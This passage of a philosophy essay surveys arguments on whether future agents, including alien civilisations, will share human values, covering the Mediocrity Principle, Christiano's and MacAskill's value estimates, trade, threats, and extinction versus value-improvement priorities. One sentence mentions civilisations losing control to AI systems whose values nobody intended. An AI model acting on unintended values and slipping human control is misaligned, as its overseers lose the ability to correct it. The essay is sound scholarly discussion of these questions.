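Competition could also favour agents who don't reflect. Buhler imagines Danes who check that their colonies will follow the moral truth, and so lose territory to French colonists who only expand. Unless the moral truth happens to favour expansion, Buhler sees no reason to expect its followers to win.

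In the comments, Wei Dai suggests that a civilisation might need to be good at philosophy to become truly powerful, and that this might include being moved by philosophy's conclusions. He points out that philosophy gave the West logic and science. If he is right, competition would favour the agents most likely to converge. Buhler replies that he hadn't seriously considered this and that it changed his view somewhat, but he notes that no amount of power can create a moral truth or make an undiscoverable one discoverable.

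Buhler also thinks Dai's suggestion requires the orthogonality thesis to be almost completely false. According to that thesis, intelligence and final goals are independent, so a very intelligent agent could want almost anything. Another commenter observes that the West's rise involved genocide and colonisation. Logic and science evidently helped people conquer others without making them kind, though much deeper reflection might still make people kind.

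### Civilisations that arose elsewhere

The majority-similarity argument doesn't extend to aliens, because nobody on Earth made them. If intelligent life is common, they may be the majority of future agents. Any similarity between their values and ours would have to come from reflection or from similar pressures on their ancestors.

*The Convergent Path to the Stars* argues that similar pressures shape the agents with the most influence over what a spacefaring civilisation will be like. On Earth, these might be the 10 or 10,000 most influential people in AI. The paper describes such agents as the winners of a long series of contests between kinds of chemistry, planets, species, regions, countries and companies. It argues that the winners elsewhere would probably also be large-brained social animals made of carbon and water that live on land and learn from each other, and that their leading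 societies would probably have valued science and economic freedom.

The post starts from what it calls the Mediocrity Principle. Under this principle, we should assume that all civilisations would produce similar value unless we have information that distinguishes ours from the others. Because we are so bad at predicting what any civilisation will do, humanity would have to look strongly abnormal to justify a different conclusion. The post doesn't claim that aliens would have our values, and it doesn't review the arguments against its own case.

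Most of the traits on the post's list are abilities or circumstances, which are compatible with many different values. Intelligent descendants of something like ants might be devoted to their nest and indifferent to everyone outside it. Evolution could still give aliens some concerns that we would recognise, such as care for their young. But it may also repeatedly produce human traits that we would rather not find in them, such as cruelty.

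The Mediocrity Principle also fits moral realism better than subjectivism. If there is an objective standard, we have no obvious reason to expect humans to come closer to it than aliens. But if the standard is our own values, or what they would become after reflection, humans start closer to it because it comes from them.

The answer affects how bad human extinction would be. An earlier post in the same series estimates that if humanity never settles space, other civilisations will take at least 84% of the resources we would have used. If they used those resources as well as we would, by our standards, extinction would lose only 16% of the value. If they used them half as well, the loss would be 58%, and if they did nothing we value, it would be 100%. The 84% estimate is very uncertain because nobody has observed another civilisation.

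Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) extends Hanson's argument about colonists at the frontier to competition between civilisations, in which those keenest to expand end up with the most territory. Buhler thinks selection within a civilisation has more room to operate and so matters far more, unless the civilisation locks in its values early. Either way, the civilisations that control the most space might share a desire to expand but differ from us in most other respects.

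Buhler is unsure how strong this effect is, partly because of Shulman's point that agents with many different aims would settle space first and pursue those aims later. His commenters add that extra ambition gains civilisations almost nothing if even mildly ambitious ones can travel at close to the speed of light. But they also argue that if the most advanced technology requires something that some agents refuse to do, such as running programs that suffer, those agents will fall behind the ones who are willing.

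One commenter also points out that many civilisations may lose control to AI systems with values nobody intended. The pressures that shaped their biological ancestors would then matter much less, and the values found in space might be closer to a random sample.

Civilisations could also resemble each other because they agree about means. Vinding's *What might we infer about optimized futures?* suggests that many kinds of technological civilisation, whether controlled by humans or AI systems, may converge on highly optimised futures. Much as the council members both voted for a clinic, two such civilisations might build similar computers and power stations around their stars, but use them for entirely different purposes.

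If neither evolution nor reflection gives civilisations common aims, they will face the problem of competition again each time two of them meet. Assadi credits this point to Lukas Finnveden and sets it aside to keep his paper manageable. A world government that had ended all rivalry on Earth would have no authority over another civilisation it met, and would have to rely on defence or trade to keep the peace.

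## Would agents who share our values make the future good?

Suppose inheritance, good engineering or reflection did leave most influence with agents who want roughly what people want today. The majority-similarity argument would still depend on step 4, that the values agents now pass on are broadly ours, and step 5, that agents with those values make a good world.

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano describes two ways the future could turn out well. In the first, people mostly want good lives for themselves, and they bargain with each other to get a world that is good to live in. In the second, some people have altruistic values like his own and use their influence to make the world better on purpose. Similarly, a town might get a hospital because residents fear falling ill or because a few of them want to help the sick. The difference matters most to patients who have nothing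 to offer in return.

Christiano thinks the altruists would produce most of the value. He considers large, happy populations a huge source of value, but self-interested people have little reason to create as many new people as they could. They also have little reason to make sure later generations can enjoy life, so most resources might end up supporting machines that experience nothing, or minds that crave survival but feel no joy. He admits this matters less to someone who thinks productive people are valuable whether or not they are happy.

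Forethought considers a more hopeful comparison. People who wanted only to enrich themselves and their families have made the whole world richer, because trade usually benefits both sides. People who want only good lives for themselves might likewise make the whole world good. But the best possible experiences might require minds very different from ours, and such people would have no reason to create those minds. They might also create digital servants with poor lives if the servants were useful.

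### How much a few altruists could do

Christiano suspects that altruists would be responsible for most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. This would require them to do more than 99 times as much good per unit of resources as everyone else.

Suppose the world has 100 units of resources. Altruists control one unit and produce 100 points of value with it. Everyone else controls the other 99 units and produces one point with each. The altruists then produce slightly more than half of the world's 199 points. But if they controlled all 100 units, the total would be 10,000 points, so the world has only about 2% of the value possible. A small group of altruists can therefore make a world good while leaving it far short of the best it could be.

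Christiano is more hopeful about humanity as a whole. He expects its long-term interests to fall short of his own values by perhaps a factor of 10, which would mean about 1,000 points in the example. He thinks a factor of 1,000, which would mean 10 points, is unlikely. His estimate assumes that people bargain successfully.

One of his reasons is that many narrow concerns are close to wide ones. Wanting your own nation to flourish is not so different from wanting people to flourish, since nationality has no moral significance in itself. This is convincing when a nation can flourish without hurting anyone else, but much less so when two nations want the same land.

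### The present world as a test

Agents with human values already control the Earth, so its present condition is some evidence of what they do with power. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) is a series of essays on how to improve futures in which humanity survives. One of them, *No Easy Eutopia*, written with Fin Moorhouse, points out that people with very different moral views all have reason to think the present world is deeply flawed. Many religious believers think that most people follow the wrong faith. Opponents of abortion object to the over 70 million abortions that take place each year, more than 100 times the number of homicides. People who care equally about all countries see millions of children die each year from easily preventable diseases.

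Greater wealth might solve some of these problems, such as the child deaths. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that many of the worst practices in history, including slavery and the subjugation of women, came from people's moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources. If so, making people with the same beliefs much richer might not be enough to make the future good.

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider what would happen if a civilisation like ours spread through space. They think most human lives are worth living, but there are three to four times as many farmed land animals as humans, about 13 times as many farmed fish, and far more wild animals. They estimate that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, where their lives are probably not worth living.

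The total depends heavily on how much each animal counts. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, a future in which humans settle space is good on balance if an animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. The square root gives small animals much more weight. An animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human counts for a ten-thousandth as much on the first method and a hundredth as much on the second. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have little confidence in the model's other assumptions either, and say that changing them could reverse the result again.

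### Why few agents would want what we think bad

Because of this uncertainty, Brauner and Grosse-Holz also make a more abstract argument, which compares what future agents will want for the world beyond themselves with what we would want after careful reflection. For example, we might want people to be happy. Some future agents might want this too, while others might want something we are neutral about, such as giant crystals, and still others might want people to be miserable.

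Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect few future agents to have values opposed to ours. If future agents reflect carefully, they may come to agree with us. If their values drift at random, they will probably end up with aims unrelated to ours, because there are far more unrelated aims than exactly opposite ones. Powerful agents tend to get what they want, so the intended effects of their actions should be good or neutral much more often than bad.

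For example, suppose agents use 30% of resources to create happiness, 69% to make crystals and 1% to create misery. If a unit of misery is as bad as a unit of happiness is good, the good outweighs the bad by 30 to 1. The argument therefore works even if only a minority of agents share our values, as long as they outnumber the agents who want the opposite.

But people sometimes want to hurt those they hate, whereas hardly any agent with aims chosen at random from all possible ones would care about those people at all. Making successors more like humans could therefore increase the shares of both kind and cruel agents. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that sadism, hatred and revenge exist, but reply that the large majority of what humans want for others seems positive.

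Critics of the argument also question whether happiness and suffering should count equally. If a unit of misery is 100 times as bad as a unit of happiness is good, the same future scores 30 minus 100, and is bad on balance. One reason to give suffering extra weight is to avoid what philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. If enough happiness can always make up for suffering, a world with billions of people in agony and a vast number whose lives are barely good could be better than one where everyone flourishes.

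The opposite view, that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, also has unpleasant implications. Anyone who holds it has to prefer an empty universe to a wonderful one with a single person in agony. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that space settlement seems good on most, but not the overwhelming majority, of views that judge the world by its inhabitants' welfare. It seems bad mainly on views that give suffering much more weight than happiness.

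### Harm that nobody intends

Agents can do enormous harm without wanting to. As Brauner and Grosse-Holz note, people developed factory farming because they wanted meat, not because they wanted animals to suffer. Future agents might create insects to help make other planets habitable, or digital minds to do their work, and these powerless beings could greatly outnumber the agents. If these beings can suffer, their lives might affect the total value of the future more than everything the agents do for each other.

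Brauner and Grosse-Holz are still cautiously optimistic. Evolution may have made animals' worst pains more intense than their pleasures, but designers could give a digital worker a happy temperament if they cared even slightly about its welfare. Some agents might also create minds purely to be happy, and these minds would produce much more happiness per unit of resources than minds designed for work would produce of either happiness or suffering.

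Whether happiness outweighs suffering can depend on the exact numbers. Suppose agents use 1% of resources for minds designed to be happy and 50% for workers who are slightly unhappy. If each percent produces 100 units of happiness in the happy minds but only one unit of suffering in the workers, happiness outweighs suffering by 100 to 50. If the workers are three times as unhappy, suffering outweighs happiness by 150 to 100. Nobody knows what these figures would be for digital minds, or whether such minds would feel anything.

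Brauner and Grosse-Holz treat the side effects of indifferent agents as random, which may be too optimistic. Farmers have bred chickens to grow so fast that many are in chronic pain, because farmers profit from fast growth but not from the chickens' comfort. Companies could similarly push digital workers harder and harder, or use them for jobs much harsher than those they were designed for. Someone in 1921 who looked at the previous century's moral progress might have predicted that people would soon cause less suffering, without foreseeing the growth of factory farming.

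If successors copy our values faithfully, they will copy our faults too. Many people love their pets but pay for factory farming, and a machine that learned their values perfectly might be just as inconsistent in how it treats digital minds.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people could also make the opposite mistake. If a society gave full voting rights to digital minds that could multiply quickly, those minds would soon outvote everyone else. This would be fine if they were wise and kind, but if human values have some special importance, almost everything that mattered could be lost. Either policy might look reasonable to most people at the time.

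### Losing a single value

Successors might resemble us in nearly every way and still lack something essential. In a well-known thought experiment, they inherit every human value except the dislike of repetition, so they find the best possible experience and repeat it until the universe runs down. In another version, they inherit our wish to feel loved but not our wish for someone to actually love us, so each spends eternity alone with a pleasant illusion of being loved. In both cases, an item-by-item comparison would show that their values were almost identical to ours.

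The examples don't persuade everyone. Someone who cares only about how good each moment feels might welcome endless repetition of the best one. The thought experiment also assumes that the whole future lacks the same value. If many groups controlled the future and each lacked a different value, some regions might be repetitive and others lonely, but the future as a whole would be less uniform.

*No Easy Eutopia* develops a more general version of this worry. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, rather than their sum or average. Each future in the table has five factors that average 80%, but the product differs greatly from one future to another.

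| Scores on the five factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on all five | 80% | 33% |
| 95% on four, 20% on one | 80% | 16% |
| 100% on four, 0% on one | 80% | 0% |

They also calculate the result if each of five factors is equally likely to score anywhere from 0% to 100%, independently of the others. The product of the five scores then averages about 3%, while a future better than 99.9% of the others scores about 48%. Only about 1.5% of futures are at least half as good as that one.

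These figures depend on every score being equally likely, which doesn't fit agents who share most of our values. If likeness to us kept every factor between 80% and 100%, the average product would be about 59%. The majority-similarity argument would then support a fairly good future, provided that likeness covered every factor that mattered, since a single overlooked factor could still ruin the result.

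MacAskill and Moorhouse give many examples of such factors, including some that matter even in what they call a "common-sense utopia". In this future, 100 billion people live happily, mostly do as they please, and have ended war and almost all animal suffering. A civilisation that filled billions of galaxies with equally happy people could be vastly better, but the utopia's inhabitants would have no complaint that might lead them to notice this.

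Making the population larger isn't a safe answer either. Suppose a civilisation creates enormous numbers of digital minds that live happily for an hour and are then switched off. If the value of a population is the total happiness in it, this could be excellent. But some philosophers think a new life makes the world better only if it contains more than a minimum amount of wellbeing. On this view, if a happy hour falls below that minimum, every such life makes the world worse.

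### Whether value has a limit

How much of this matters depends on whether the future can be only so good. If there is no limit, and twice the resources can produce twice the value, a perfect society that occupies only the Milky Way achieves a tiny fraction of what is possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that our civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies. They also think the best uses of resources are probably far better than ordinary good ones. A mostly great future, which they define as one at least half as good as the best that humanity could realistically achieve, would then have to use most of those galaxies in almost exactly the right way.

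Many people will reject one consequence of this position. If value has no limit, a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a nearly perfect future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, because the utopia occupies only one solar system. Anyone who thinks the utopia is better has some reason to believe that value has a limit, and that a future can be close to the best without being vast.

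But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even most views with a limit make a great future hard to reach. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small to come near it. A great future is easier to reach only if the limit applies to what humanity adds.

Even then, it matters how the good and the bad combine. Suppose one star's worth of utopia gets humanity halfway to the limit on value, and one star's worth of misery is as bad as that is good. Suppose also that a civilisation fills 10 billion trillion stars with happy people and one star with miserable people. If the limit applies to the good and the bad separately, the happy stars are worth almost 100% of the limit and the miserable star subtracts 50%, so it removes about half the value of the future.

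If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, one miserable star hardly matters, and a great future is relatively easy to reach. But this method also has strange implications. A million galaxies of misery, balanced by enough happy galaxies, would have zero total value, no better than extinction. Adding one small utopia around a single star would make that same future mostly great.

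MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a great future is probably a narrow target. Their argument is strongest for people who want as much value as possible and are willing to take large risks for it. For someone satisfied with a common-sense utopia, agents who broadly share our values might well be enough.

### Trade between different values

Groups that disagree about the best future might still be able to give each other most of what they want. Forethought compares this to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because few other people want them as much.

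In the same way, one group might want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while another wants as many happy beings as possible and doesn't mind where they live. If each group starts with half of every galaxy, the first can trade its share of the distant galaxies for the rest of the Milky Way. The first group then gets everything it wants, and the second gets all but one of 20 billion galaxies. A minority that cares about digital minds could also pay everyone else to treat them well, if good treatment were cheap.

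Groups can also pool their resources. Suppose one group wants bliss, the other wants wisdom, and each controls half of everything. If they act separately, each gets 50% of what it would get if it controlled everything. If they instead use all their resources to create people who are both blissful and wise, and each group thinks such people are 70% as good as its own ideal, both get 70%. If each group thinks such people are only 30% as good, both get 30%, so they do better acting separately.

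Similar values don't always make trade easier. Forethought imagines two believers who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods. Neither can offer the other much, but either could easily make a deal with an environmentalist who wants to protect forests. So future groups with almost the same values could gain less from trade than groups with different but compatible aims. Forethought is especially doubtful about trade between groups that could each put unlimited resources to use, since their ideal uses are likely to be too different to combine.

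Advanced AI could make bargains easier by finding good deals and making contracts impossible to break. But trade also depends on who has something to offer. If a few people seize power, there may be no one in a position to bargain for the values that matter most. If everything goes to a vote, the majority might ban something it barely cares about but a minority values enormously.

Threats are a more serious problem. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to torture millions of animals unless Bob gives her half of his galaxies. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat. If he agrees, she gains resources that he would have used for good. Kind people are probably less willing to make such threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

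Carrying out a few threats could undo a lot of good. If suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness, using 1% of resources to carry out threats would cancel all the happiness the other 99% could produce. Forethought considers how likely trade is to produce a mostly great future under different moral views, assuming that at least some people hold the correct view and want to act on it.

| Moral view | If people carry out some threats | If people prevent threats |
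|---|---|---|
| Value has a limit, bad is subtracted from good first, and bad doesn't count much more | Likely | Likely |
| As above, but bad counts much more than good | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| Value has a limit that applies to good and bad separately | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| Value has no limit | Uncertain, or unlikely if bad counts much more | Unlikely unless different ideals can share resources |

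Forethought concludes that preventing threats would be worthwhile even if it required considerable sacrifices. It admits that it has not studied threats in much depth, and that researchers publish little about them because spreading the idea could make threats more common.

### Preventing extinction or improving values

Christiano and MacAskill disagree about what people should work on now, even though their estimates of how good the future will be are close. Christiano's factor of 10 implies that a future guided by humanity's combined values would be about 10% as good as one guided by his own. MacAskill once expected a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 1% of its potential value, but Forethought reports that the arguments about reflection and trade have raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

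Christiano concludes that avoiding disruptions is more important than changing people's values. He expects selection for patience to give altruists more influence anyway, though he still thinks it is worth trying to speed this up. MacAskill sees a larger opportunity in improving the future we get if we survive. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the best possible future, making survival certain would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best possible future. Making every surviving civilisation as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. With these figures, raising the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of extinction.

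This compares the size of two problems, not how easy they are to solve. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his position is that the long-run future is hard to improve, and he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. His suggestions include preventing small groups from taking power, giving advanced AI good values and the ability to reflect on them, and deciding fairly who may claim resources in space.

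Tomasik, in an essay on Reducing Suffering, compares preventing extinction with winning supporters for particular values. He takes the example of people who want to fill the universe with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. If other futures are worth almost nothing to them, the expected value of the future is:

P × s

P is the chance that humanity settles space, and s is the share of future resources that their side will control. Raising either by 1% does the same good, so they should work on whichever is easier to raise. Tomasik thinks that an organisation with a budget of several million dollars would be lucky to reduce extinction risk by 0.1%, but that it might increase the number of supporters by 1%, 5% or 10%.

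This advantage disappears for popular values. If a movement already has 50 million supporters, 50,000 new ones increase its size by only 0.1%. And if agents who share the movement's values will already control 80% of the future, as an optimist might hope, persuasion can increase that share by at most a quarter, to 100%. Someone who accepts the majority-similarity argument therefore has good reason to work on preventing extinction.

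The result also depends on how much a future that follows other people's values is worth. Tomasik calls this E and guesses that it is below 0.001, on a scale where a future full of utilitronium is worth 1. Suppose one person in 100,000 supports utilitronium, one project reduces extinction risk by 0.1%, and another increases the number of supporters by 10%. If E is 0.0001, his formula makes winning supporters about nine times as valuable as reducing extinction risk. If E is 0.1, as Christiano's factor of 10 would suggest, reducing extinction risk is about 100 times as valuable as winning supporters. Much of the practical dispute is therefore about how large E is.

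Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the chance to leave this question to wiser descendants, who could decide whether to settle space, is only a small reason to prevent extinction. They argue that descendants wise and unselfish enough to stay home for moral reasons would probably have settled space well anyway, and that cruel or indifferent ones would go regardless. In their model, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option to stay home adds only about 0.07.

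They also argue that pessimists should consider who might settle space if humans don't. If another civilisation has a 50% chance of taking the same resources, human extinction reduces expected harm only if that civilisation would do less than twice as much harm as humans. Even critics who doubt that human survival would be good on balance oppose any attempt to cause extinction, because it would be violent, destroy trust and might easily lead to something worse.

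Tomasik has since changed his mind about part of his argument. He credits Christiano's post *Against moral advocacy* with persuading him that compromise is more valuable than he had thought. If every group spends its money on recruiting people from the others, their efforts may largely cancel out, and they would all do better to cooperate. He still favours using arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they really care about, because this doesn't set one group against another. He also suggests building institutions that help groups with different values reach and keep agreements, which could benefit all of them whichever values become most common.
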